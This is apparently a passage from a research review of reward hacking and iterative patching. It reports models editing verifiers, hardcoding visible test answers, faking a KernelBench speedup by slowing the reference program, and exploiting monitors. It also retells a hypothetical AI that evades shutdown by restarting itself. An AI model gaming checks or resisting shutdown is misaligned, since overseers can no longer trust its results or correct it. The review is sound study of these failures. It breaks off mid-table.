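An unhackable reward also doesn't guarantee an acceptable optimum. Suppose the robot must choose one of the three routes outright, and a reward gives 8 to both the edge and the middle and −91 to the counter. This reward never reverses the designers' preferences, so it is unhackable on these three policies. But the optimizer may choose the middle and break a white vase, because that route ties for first place. The problem here comes only from the tie, because when an unhackable reward has a single best policy, no other policy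 in the set is better by the designers' standards.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves, under its assumptions, that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies: the optimal policy for the repaired reward and a reference policy. This is much weaker than being unhackable across all the policies a system could learn.

Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem of open sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such reversals also occur among policies within any fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. But the paper acknowledges that small and rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, so it proposes a looser definition, for errors in an AI's model of its environment, that counts a reversal only if both differences in value exceed a chosen threshold. A similar threshold for reward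 functions would ignore the robot's one extra vase in a thousand trips.

### Patches that open new loopholes

So far the patches have only removed loopholes. Suppose instead that the designers start with L loopholes, close one with each patch, and open r new ones on average each time. Closing the original L creates about Lr more, closing those creates Lr², and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

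L + Lr + Lr² + … = L/(1 − r).

With 20 loopholes at the start, the designers should expect to need 40 patches if r is 0.5, 200 if r is 0.9, and 400 if r is 0.95. A small error in estimating r can therefore change the forecast a lot when r is close to 1.

When r is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, but the loop could still end by luck. Suppose each patch has a 60% chance of opening two new loopholes and a 40% chance of opening none, so r is 1.2. The chain of patches from any one starting loophole then dies out with probability 2/3, and the chance that all 20 chains die out is about 1 in 3,300.

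The model assumes that r stays constant and that patches don't affect one another. Both assumptions are doubtful, since designers may get better with practice, or each new patch may become more likely to go wrong as special rules accumulate. r is also hard to measure. The adversary found new exploits in most of the repaired grading criteria, but this doesn't show that r was high, because many of those exploits may have existed before the repair. To estimate r, the researchers would have to try each new exploit on the old version as well. Lenat's account of the Eurisko tournament does describe a case with r above 1.

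### An option space that keeps growing

New loopholes can also appear because the optimizer gains new options. Suppose this adds g loopholes a week while the designers make m patches a week. The number of loopholes falls only if

m(1 − r) > g.

With 20 loopholes, five patches a week and r at 0.5, the designers close a net 2.5 loopholes a week and finish in eight weeks. If growth adds two loopholes a week, they need 40 weeks to finish, and after that they must make four patches a week to keep new loopholes from accumulating. If growth adds three a week, they fall further behind each week.

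So the loop can end only if growth in the option space eventually stops producing loopholes. This can happen even if the space keeps growing, because an existing patch may already cover the new options. For example, a ban on breaking any vase would have covered the options the robot gained with its longer arm.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, are more pessimistic. They describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their model assumes that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation measures only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has limited effort. The agent gives a share λ of its attention to the evaluation and the rest to what the designers value. They prove that the result is always worse than the best achievable one.

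How much worse the result is depends partly on λ. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one of them, at its true value. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and achieves 95% of the best possible total. If λ is 0.9, it achieves 77%. The proof shows that neither result can be perfect, but not that either is unacceptable, so it doesn't rule out patching that ends with an acceptable result.

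Wang and Huang's argument also depends heavily on the assumption that some quality always goes unmeasured. Without that assumption, if a task has N qualities and the evaluation covers K, designers who add one missing quality with each patch will finish after N − K patches. Wang and Huang acknowledge that complete coverage is technically possible in formal verification, but consider it unrealistic for general AI.

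They also reject the idea that a single overall score could cover everything, arguing that one number controls only one dimension. I don't think this objection works even within their model, where the designers' own objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. An agent that maximized that number would reach the best outcome by definition. A single number can therefore be enough, but it is hard to find one that responds correctly to every quality.

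Wang and Huang's result about growth concerns agents with many tools. They assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and that a fixed fraction α of all pairs of tools adds another. For T tools, the number of qualities is at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2.

If α is 0.1 and this minimum is exact, 10 tools give about 15 qualities, 100 give 595, and 1,000 give 50,950. If the designers can make only one check per tool, their coverage falls from 69% to 17% and then to 2%. In general, coverage falls towards zero if the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools and checking each quality uses at least some fixed amount of them.

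This conclusion follows from assumptions that may not hold. If each new tool interacts with at most five others, the number of qualities grows only in proportion to the number of tools, and a proportional budget can keep up. Wang and Huang defend a positive α by arguing that agents would otherwise gain nothing from combining tools, but a few useful combinations per tool would provide a gain. If one check covers a family of interactions, as a ban on deleting files with any tool might, the resources needed per quality have no fixed minimum.

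They then infer that hacking becomes more severe as coverage falls, but this doesn't follow. If the square-root example, with λ at 0.5, had 100 equally valuable qualities and the evaluation measured only one, coverage would drop from 50% to 1%, but the agent would achieve 99.5% of the best possible total, up from 95%. It would spend a little too much effort on the measured quality and divide the rest evenly. If the evaluation rewarded that one quality at 100 times its true value, the agent would achieve only about 20%. So severity depends on how strongly the evaluation distorts the agent's priorities, as well as on how much it leaves out.

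### Programs that no finite rulebook can clear

Designers who know exactly what they want may still be unable to tell whether they have got it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper applies a fixed, clear rule that a program must never perform a certain action, which the paper pictures as opening a safe. The programs can express any computation and have no time limit, and the gatekeeper must back every approval with evidence that a machine can check.

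Under these assumptions, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens. But no rulebook can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. For any computation, someone could write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. A rulebook that approved all the safe programs and no others could therefore be used to identify every computation that never finishes, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no general procedure can do this.

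Some of these programs are short and easy to read. One checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if any of them is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

The designers can also directly construct a safe program that is missing from any rulebook that never approves an unsafe one. They write a program that searches the rulebook for its own approval and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook approved this program, it would be approving one that opens the safe. The rulebook therefore never approves it, and the program never opens the safe. This omitted safe program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure. The designers can add a rule that approves it, but the new rulebook will omit another safe program in the same way, so a patching loop that aims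 to approve every safe program never ends.

Most designers don't need to approve every safe program, though. Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can work whenever there is a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may leave out any number of other safe programs. For example, a gatekeeper could easily recognize all the two-line programs that load a number and return it, and approve only those. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run in the core of an operating system, similarly rejects any program it can't prove safe. So the theorem allows for a patching loop with an acceptable end point, as long as some program on the list does the job well enough.

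The assumption of unlimited time is also easy to drop. If every program must stop within T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for T steps and see what happens. But a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this. A program can include the gatekeeper's code, use it to compute the verdict on itself, and then do the opposite. The verdict will be wrong whenever the program has enough steps left to act on it. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight gatekeepers at eight different time limits. The one that ran each program for the full time was always right, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time.

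Ordinary programs cause much less trouble. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but watching 32 steps missed very few. Watching 128 steps missed none at any program length. These results are less reassuring for an optimizer, because it searches for high scores instead of generating programs at random. However, it would need to know a good deal about its gatekeeper to construct self-referring programs.

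Designers can also choose rules that are easier to confirm. If a rule requires a program to publish a signed record before it acts, a finite run can show conclusively that the program did so. By contrast, no finite run can confirm that a program with unlimited time will never open the safe.

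## How much does one patch cover?

A patching loop may need ten rounds or several hundred, depending largely on patch coverage. Suppose L loopholes outrank the best acceptable option, and each patch closes a share c of the remaining ones without opening any more. After n patches, the number left is

L(1 − c)ⁿ.

If L is 1,000, the designers need 10 patches to bring this number below one when c is 50%, 66 when c is 10%, and 688 when c is 1%.

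A patch covers many loopholes when they share a cause and the patch removes it, as with a ban on breaking any vase. The pessimistic view is that few patches for human values can cover this much, because those values consist of many separate details and a patch usually supplies only one.

### Values with many details

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple solutions would only move it elsewhere. Sometimes this happens because the AI has a lasting reason to get around each patch. For example, an AI can achieve most goals better if nobody shuts it down. If its designers subtract a million points for deleting its shutdown code, it keeps the code and restarts itself after each shutdown. If they penalize that too, it builds a separate machine to continue its work while it is off.

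Patching can also fail because what people want is complicated. In a variant of the happiness story, the designers eventually explain that people should experience events that naturally cause happiness, instead of having pleasure forced on their brains. The AI then proposes to put everyone in a simulated world, because the new specification doesn't require the events to be real.

According to Arbital, the details of human values are largely independent, so getting one right doesn't make the others right. The outcome that scores highest on a simple objective will almost certainly be bad in some respect the objective leaves out. A patch adds one detail, but the patched objective is still simple and has the same weakness. If an objective is missing 200 independent details and each omission creates five loopholes, a patch that supplies one detail closes five of the 1,000 loopholes, and the designers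 need 200 patches to close them all.

The page compares this with past attempts by AI researchers to capture everyday reasoning in logical rules. For example, a ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but not during an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, so researchers devised "nonmonotonic" logics, in which it can. These accumulated more and more special cases. Causal models later handled such examples compactly by representing burglars and earthquakes as competing explanations for the same alarm.

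This comparison gives some reason for optimism, because the special cases piled up while researchers had the wrong kind of representation and stopped piling up once somebody found a better one. Arbital accepts that causal reasoning and mathematics have a common core of this kind. A system that can prove several very hard theorems probably doesn't need separate programming for the next one. The page denies that human values have such a core, but suggests looking for safety properties that do, because a good enough set of them could make a powerful AI safe without endless patching.

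The argument is most convincing for an AI that can change almost everything people care about. A robot that cleans a shop can affect far fewer of those things, so its designers may run out of loopholes to patch sooner. The argument also concerns simple specifications, whereas a system that learns from examples can pick up many details at once.

### Learning what the patches have in common

Armstrong told the story of the vase-breaking robot to argue for this kind of learning, in which the robot itself works out what its separate patches were all meant to prevent. Armstrong pointed out that even the rule about white vases requires some learning, since the robot has to recognize them in every place and every light. With enough varied examples, an AI might even infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children. But Armstrong also asked whether the AI might just learn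 to manipulate the people who write the patches.

One reader thought the story underestimated designers. A child who is shouted at for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that blue ones may be broken, and people who patch real systems usually know them well enough to write a fairly general fix. Another reader hoped that neural networks would tend to learn the broad rule because it is simpler.

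Someone replying to this second reader identified the main weakness. A preference for simplicity helps when the intended rule is the simpler one, as it is with vases. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits everything the AI has seen, even though it is not what they want. The Occam learner in program synthesis recovers from such mistakes because a reliable teacher rejects each wrong proposal, but people may not notice the wrong rule until the AI finds a way to press the button itself.

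### Treating a patch as evidence

Two years later, the proposal became more specific. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, suggested that an AI should treat a prohibition as information about what its designers value, while allowing for how narrow and overconfident they tend to be. Its objective would be

W + Δ,

where W is the designers' best attempt to write down the goal and Δ represents how W might be wrong.

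In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid loses a point for every turn before it reaches a flag. Its designers subtract 100 points for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby and crushes some vases instead. An AI with a suitable Δ would treat the baby as one example of the things it shouldn't crush. From other labelled examples, it might estimate that people value one in six kinds of object, at 10 points each. The robot then takes a nine-turn route over two unfamiliar objects, for an expected loss of 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points.

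But suppose people looking back at the damage value one object in three. They first guess one in twelve, then correct this to one in nine and then one in six, and stop there. Because the corrections all go in the same direction, the robot can extrapolate to one in three. It then takes a route that crushes only one object. The table works through this example, using invented lengths for the two longer routes.

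| Route | Turns | Objects crushed | Expected cost if people value 1 in 6 | If they value 1 in 3 | If they value 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 2 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 19 |
| Medium | 11 | 1 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 16 |
| Long | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Here, one general correction protects objects that nobody has listed, but it also makes the robot detour around things that turn out to be worthless.

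In the comments, Wei Dai asked how the AI could discover a doubt that its designers had never expressed. The designers might, for example, assign zero value to some terrible kind of computation and include no uncertainty about it. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was underdeveloped and that he mainly wanted to show that the problem can be beaten in some circumstances. The robot could correct its designers' estimate because it already knew which quantity they were estimating.

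Dai also objected that an AI that never resolves its uncertainty could waste enormous resources on things people might value but don't. It might even resist correction, so its safety would depend mostly on a separate way of keeping it correctable. Armstrong thought the waste could be acceptable if the alternative was probably a disaster, especially if people gain less and less from additional resources.

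Charlie Steiner raised a related problem about how the AI models people. The model that best predicts a person may be a detailed physical one that contains no values. Steiner called this a "nearest unblocked model" problem, and thought the AI would have to score models on more than how well they predict.

### Repairing a reward that is mostly right

A single correction can also go a long way if most of the specification is already good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* builds on this idea with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the designers' original reward function and adds a learned correction, g, to the reward for each step:

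new reward = original reward + g.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, which might come from a few human demonstrations. A judge says which run is better in each pair. The method then relearns g from all the comparisons so far, using a neural network.

The training objective has three parts. The first makes the new reward agree with the judge. The second keeps the correction g close to zero on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The third keeps g close to zero on the better run in pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, so that g mostly lowers the reward of the worse run. The second and third parts get weaker over time in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

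The paper includes a simple example in which this works extremely well. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Option | Original reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B (the reference policy's choice) | 3 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

The optimizer chooses A. The judge prefers B, so the method lowers A's reward below 3. The optimizer then chooses C, the best option. One comparison is enough however many options there are, as long as A is the only bad one that outranks C. Comparing random pairs would take an average of n/2 attempts to include A, or 500 attempts for 1,000 options.

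The patch changes the reward of only one option. It succeeds because the original reward correctly ranked C above the others. If D's true value were 12, the loop would still settle on C. The judge would prefer C to B, the reward would already rank them that way, and nobody would ever look at D.

### What the repair method guarantees

The researchers prove a stronger result for a version of the method that sometimes explores other policies. They bound its regret, which is the total amount by which the policies it tries fall short of the best possible policy. After T rounds, the regret is at most proportional to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round falls in proportion to 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.

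This result assumes that the true value of a run is a weighted sum of known features. That is a large concession for anyone who thinks value is complex, because the designers must already know every feature that matters and lack only the weights. The assumption also explains why each comparison is so useful, since learning about one weight helps to evaluate every run that involves that feature.

The bound doesn't limit the number of patches, because total regret can keep growing while the average shrinks. The researchers tested the result in three environments with six states each. Over the second half of 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T. However, they had to use a much narrower confidence margin than their theorem requires, because with the theorem's margin the method would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

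This kind of exploration is impractical in more realistic environments, so the main experiments leave it out. A different theorem covers this simpler version. If the optimal policy for the repaired reward is the same as in the previous round, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy when judged by the true goal.

The judge has already compared every possible run of this policy with every possible run of the reference policy, and the repaired reward matches all of those judgments. Since the policy is optimal for that reward, none of its runs can rank below a reference run, so the judge can't consider any of them worse either.

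This depends on strong assumptions. The judge must never make a mistake, and must rank runs by how far their decisions fell short of optimal ones. The comparisons must include every run that either policy could produce, and training must find the optimal policy each time. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy ever stops changing. And if the reference policy is poor, a policy that is at least as good may still be poor.

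### Four repaired rewards

The method did well in simulations even though they didn't meet all of these assumptions. The researchers tested it on four tasks with known flaws in their rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | It left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low |
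| Giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes | It put the cost of treatment first | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Controlling automated cars that join a motorway | It measured average speed | Blocked the slip road so that other cars couldn't join |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | It counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Went to a sprinkler that made them look watered |

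A program with access to the true reward simulated human preferences, including some random errors. Each round used 361 comparisons for the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic.

The repaired rewards produced policies that outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. With nine repetitions, in every task except traffic, the method significantly outperformed every rival in at least one round. No rival significantly outperformed it after the first comparisons.

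One rival method shows how much a repair depends on what the judge sees. It also learned a correction to the original reward, but it compared the current policy's runs only with one another. In the tomato task, all these runs headed for the sprinkler. The judge preferred the ones that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the repair made those few tomatoes more rewarding, and the policy never went to the others. A reference policy gives the judge different behaviour to compare with these runs. A randomly initialized reference policy worked nearly as well in most cases, so it doesn't have to be a good one.

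The original reward matters more. When the researchers replaced it with a random one in the tomato task, the method didn't come close to the best performance. The method also did worse in that task when they doubled the noise in the preferences, so judgments that had been right 90% of the time were right only 75%.

They then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. The traffic and pandemic policies did as well as before or better. The insulin policy also did well at first but deteriorated with much more training, so its repaired reward was safe to optimize only up to a point. The researchers therefore sensibly recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

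### Retraining the reward model

Chatbot developers run a similar loop on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, developers can collect comparisons of the new answers, retrain the reward model and start again.

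In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this loop. Their language model had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the people. They compared answers to 1,000 instructions in each round and repeated most experiments eight times.

After one round, intensive training eventually drove the language model's score from the large judge below zero, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even when training moved the model equally far from its starting point. Most of the methods improved little after the third round, and every design still left some exploitation of the reward model after the fourth.

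Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the newest comparisons was less effective, as was using a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was also less effective than pooling the data, although the gap was smaller with reward models of 160 million parameters.

Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version, the model couldn't recover from earlier exploitation, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. So a better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a system that has already learned to exploit an older one.

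The experiment used small models and a simulated judge, and four rounds are too few to tell whether the remaining exploitation would eventually disappear. It does show that comparisons from earlier rounds remain useful, because a later round can partly undo an earlier repair if developers discard the comparisons used to make it.

### Does penalizing one hack reduce others?

Language models might do what Armstrong hoped for and learn from a few prohibited hacks to avoid others. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this fairly directly. It gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checked the answer. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the program or the puzzle.

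Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was first trained on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which involved cheating. It was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check, and it ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles.

This also affected its behaviour on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. It cheated differently there, by writing code that only reproduced the answers to the visible tests. Of the solutions that passed these tests, 38% were of this kind, compared with 3% for the original model.

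In another version of the experiment, the researchers cut the reward for tampering with the puzzle files by 25%, 50% or 75%. Even with the largest cut, a successful cheat still earned a quarter of the full reward, while an honest failure earned nothing. The penalties never applied to the kind of cheating measured on HumanEval or on a harder set of problems from the website LeetCode. Larger penalties still consistently led to less cheating on HumanEval, down to 15%, and the rate on the LeetCode problems fell from 14% to 3%.

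So the penalty prevented about two-thirds of the increase on HumanEval. This is good evidence that its effects spread to another kind of hack, but the model still cheated five times as often as it had originally. The penalty may have mainly stopped training from teaching a general habit of cheating, without teaching a general rule against it. Khalifa and colleagues tested this transfer in only one model, and they identified cheating with another AI, whose judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

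The penalty also left the HumanEval loophole open. It made the model less likely to reproduce the visible answers, but a different optimizer could still score well by doing so. If developers later trained the same model to pass those visible tests, the training would reward cheating again.

Telling the model not to cheat worked badly. A strict warning during training suppressed the cheating but also reduced honest success on the puzzles to zero. With a milder warning, honest success settled near 40%. Removing the cheating examples before training was more effective. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

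How much a patch covers also depends on how developers use the hacks they find. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognize this from the reward model's internal activity. They then used the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. Llama-3.1-8B cheated on 3.8% of coding tasks before reinforcement learning and 56.9% after ordinary training. The rate after training fell to 32.3% when they retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found, and to 18.4% when they used the auditor instead.

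Beigi and colleagues report that an auditor trained on one type of problem also helps with others. They studied three types: cheating on code, writing needlessly long answers, and agreeing with users who are wrong. The problems also spread from one type to another. A model trained only to cheat on code became 22.5% more likely to give in to users, although its training didn't reward this.

### When hacking itself generalizes

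Several other experiments trained models to hack and then looked for new hacks. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that models trained on harmless examples went on to exploit unfamiliar reward functions and to fake a chess victory by tampering with the game's software. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, after learning to hack in one group of coding environments, also hacked in others with a different structure.

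This makes it more plausible that a patch could have broad effects, because the hacks seem to share a learned tendency. But a tendency that spreads easily may still be hard to remove, and how readily it spreads varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports training models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit and testing them on 13 other types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without this request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

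The two models were therefore about equally able to find new exploits, but one used them unasked far more often than the other. EleutherAI also tried to use reinforcement learning to teach smaller Qwen 3 models to hack. The models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for hacks. A penalty for one hack may likewise have broad effects in one family of models and hardly any in another.

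### Penalties that don't name a hack

Developers can also try to discourage hacking without identifying particular exploits. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests a penalty on answers that the original model would rarely give in its ordinary persona. A newly discovered exploit is likely to be such an answer. Without any such penalty, one model's hacking rate reached 49.8% during reinforcement learning. The new penalty effectively suppressed hacking in all test conditions while keeping the improvement in accuracy.

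A more common penalty for any departure from the original model's behaviour also stopped the hacking when it was strong enough. But it kept accuracy within three percentage points of the original model's, so it blocked most of the useful learning too. Both methods rely on the original model rarely hacking, so they would offer little protection against exploits it already used often.

A penalty for detected hacking has a different weakness, because the optimizer can exploit the detector too. *Steering RL Training* compares penalizing answers that a monitor flags with dropping those answers from training. Penalties reduced hacking more, but with less accurate monitors they also hurt coding performance more. In some cases, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

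Closing known routes one at a time can also leave many others open. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding environments that the model's developers had already cleaned up to remove ways of finding leaked solutions. When they had an agent search for more, it found many exploits that they had not seen during training and that the clean-up did not cover.

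## What happened when researchers ran the patching loop?

The exploits left after the clean-up in *MiMo-V2.6* might have been the last few or a small part of a much larger number. One way to find out is to keep patching, as several teams did in 2026. On one set of programming tasks, patching eventually stopped all of the test attacks. In a set of simulated laws, new loopholes kept turning up over 100 rounds.

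### An attacker, a fixer and an honest solver

Before building their loop, Zhong and colleagues measured how common loopholes were. They asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the verifiers. At least one model succeeded on 323 of the tasks, or 16%.

Many of these tasks had several unrelated loopholes. One asked for a virtual display that supports three screen sizes, and the models found three ways to fake it: installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process, and replacing the program that reports the sizes. Patching one of these leaves the other two open, so the researchers needed a method that keeps going after the first fix.

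In their loop, AI agents act as attacker, fixer and solver. In each round, the attacker gets up to three tries at passing the verifier without doing the task, and it can learn from failed tries. If one succeeds, the fixer studies what the attacker did and edits the verifier to block it. The solver then attempts the task honestly. If the solver passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the system discards the patch, and the fixer tries again in the next round with a record of what went wrong. The loop ends when all three of the attacker's tries in a round fail, when the fixer decides three times in a row that the attacker solved the task legitimately, or after ten rounds.

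Two additions help a fairly weak model find more loopholes. The attacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers working on different tasks share any patch that isn't specific to one task. If a fixer only imports shared patches in a round, that round doesn't count towards the ten.

Access to the verifier's code mattered on one KernelBench task, where the verifier calculates speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by that of the submitted program. An attacker that had read this code slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the verifier reported a speedup of almost 94,000 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code used this trick.

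### KernelBench: no test attack still worked

All the KernelBench tasks in this experiment use the same checking code, which runs the submitted program, times it, and compares its output with the reference program's. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on these tasks for about a day, with Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer.

The researchers then tested the verifier for one task, multiplying square matrices, with submissions from stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 133 attacks based on 15 publicly reported exploits, 49 attacks with no hints, and 49 honest solutions. An attack counted as successful if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 12 times. The researchers scored the same submissions with versions of the verifier saved after different rounds.

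The table shows the verifier as the loop left it and also with the later repair that relaxed two over-strict defences.

| Verifier | Known exploits that worked | Free attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
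| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 11, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 13, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attackers' submissions were the same throughout, so the rebound at round 5 can't have come from attackers finding a way around the patches. It also appears only in the relaxed verifier. The two over-strict defences were probably blocking most of the attacks at that stage, so loosening them let the attacks back in. By round 8 the fixers had added other defences that blocked the attacks even with those two loosened. Attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 hardly rebounded. Its free attacks worked 2% of the time at both rounds 2 and 5, down from 61% originally, and they too fell to 0% by round 8.

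Sharing patches between tasks helped a lot. Every task uses the same checking code, so a patch written for one can protect them all. The final verifier for matrix multiplication contained defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Some of these defences run the reference program and the submission as separate processes, and others make the test inputs unpredictable.

Sharing also spread the mistake that blocked the standard method of submitting custom code. At round 11, a fixer happened to test the defences on a legitimate program of its own, found that they rejected it, and narrowed one of the defences. That raised the legitimate pass rate for Gemini's solutions to 94%. Over the next two rounds, the broad version returned from other tasks, whose fixers hadn't run this test, and the rate fell back to 0%.

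Even the improved verifier at round 11 accepted only 22% of Claude's honest solutions. Claude's programs often set up their own link to a mathematics library and reused it, whereas Gemini's usually used a shared one. Another defence ran each trial in a fresh thread, which broke Claude's links but not the shared one. So if a solver always works in one style, damage to honest work in another style can go unnoticed.

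The 0% result is impressive but limited. If 6% of free attacks could still succeed, 49 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. The attackers also received no feedback from the verifier. Zhong and colleagues argue that reusing the same submissions is therefore fair, because an attacker that learns nothing about the verifier would behave the same way against any version. That is reasonable for a one-off test, but during training a model receives a score after each attempt and can adjust to a new patch.

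The loop's own attacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. So the loop had not converged even in the weakest sense, which requires only that the current attacker find nothing more. The patches had only gone beyond the attacks in the test. When the researchers turned off sharing but still let the attacker read the code, the loop stopped at round 8, with 2% of Gemini's known exploits still working.

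### Terminal Bench: fewer attacks, but most tasks still open

Terminal Bench covers a much wider variety of work. Zhong and colleagues ran the same loop on 77 of its tasks, this time with Gemini 3 Flash as the solver too. Gemini 3.1 Pro again supplied the test attacks:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploits that worked | 50% | 39% |
| Free attacks that worked | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

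Some of the free attacks that passed were honest solutions, because the attacker had ignored its instructions and done the task. With these excluded, the attack success rate still fell from 31.5% to 12.7%, so the improvement is real.

The figures for whole tasks are less encouraging. After the patches, at least one of three free attacks still worked on 30% of tasks, down from 56%. At least one of the eight known exploits still worked on 92% of tasks, so someone who had read the public reports could still cheat on almost all of them. The most effective of the eight succeeded 73% of the time, down from 87%.

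The known exploits came from human researchers and all interfere with software that the tests depend on. Zhong and colleagues say that such exploits can require creative leaps that current agents miss. Their fixers patched only what the attacker found, so it makes sense that the patches worked better against attacks that another AI had devised.

An honest solver limited the damage to legitimate work but didn't prevent it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how easily an AI-written repair can go wrong. An AI wrote tests to block exploits on a set of software-repair tasks, and Rajan ran each test on the task's correct solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution. In a run without that check, an AI judge concluded that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were secure. Rajan then ran the new tests on both the exploits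 and the correct solutions, and could confirm only one task as secure.

On some tasks, no change to the verifier can help. One Terminal Bench task tells the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The verifier runs inside a container without access to the underlying disk, so it can't tell whether the agent overwrote the file before deleting it. Any patch that rejects the shortcut of only deleting the file will also reject the honest solution. The designers would have to change the environment so that the two actions leave different evidence.

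### SocioHack: loopholes in simulated laws

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a patching loop in a far more open-ended domain. Their test environment, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated regulatory settings. The researchers built 32 of them by taking real rules and removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented settings with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those into fictional worlds.

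In each round, a language model writes six plans for doing well under the rules. For example, it may play a traveller who earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. A second model identifies which actions from a fixed list each plan involves, estimates the consequences and calculates a score. Nobody tells the first model to look for loopholes.

When a plan exploits a loophole, an AI writes a patch in ordinary language, and the system adds it to the rules for the next round. Any later plan that violates a patch gets no reward. Other plans get more reward for higher scores, plus a bonus for beating the best score so far. The first model, which writes the plans, then trains on these rewards, so it adapts to the patches, unlike the attackers that tested KernelBench.

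After ten rounds, the trained model had found loopholes that 61% of the historical amendments had closed. When the same model saw the growing list of patches but did not train, the figure was 43%.

### Did the loopholes keep coming?

Liu and colleagues extended the loop to 100 rounds in five of the historical environments:

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (counting from 0) | Plans that passed in the last round |
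|---|---|---|---|---|
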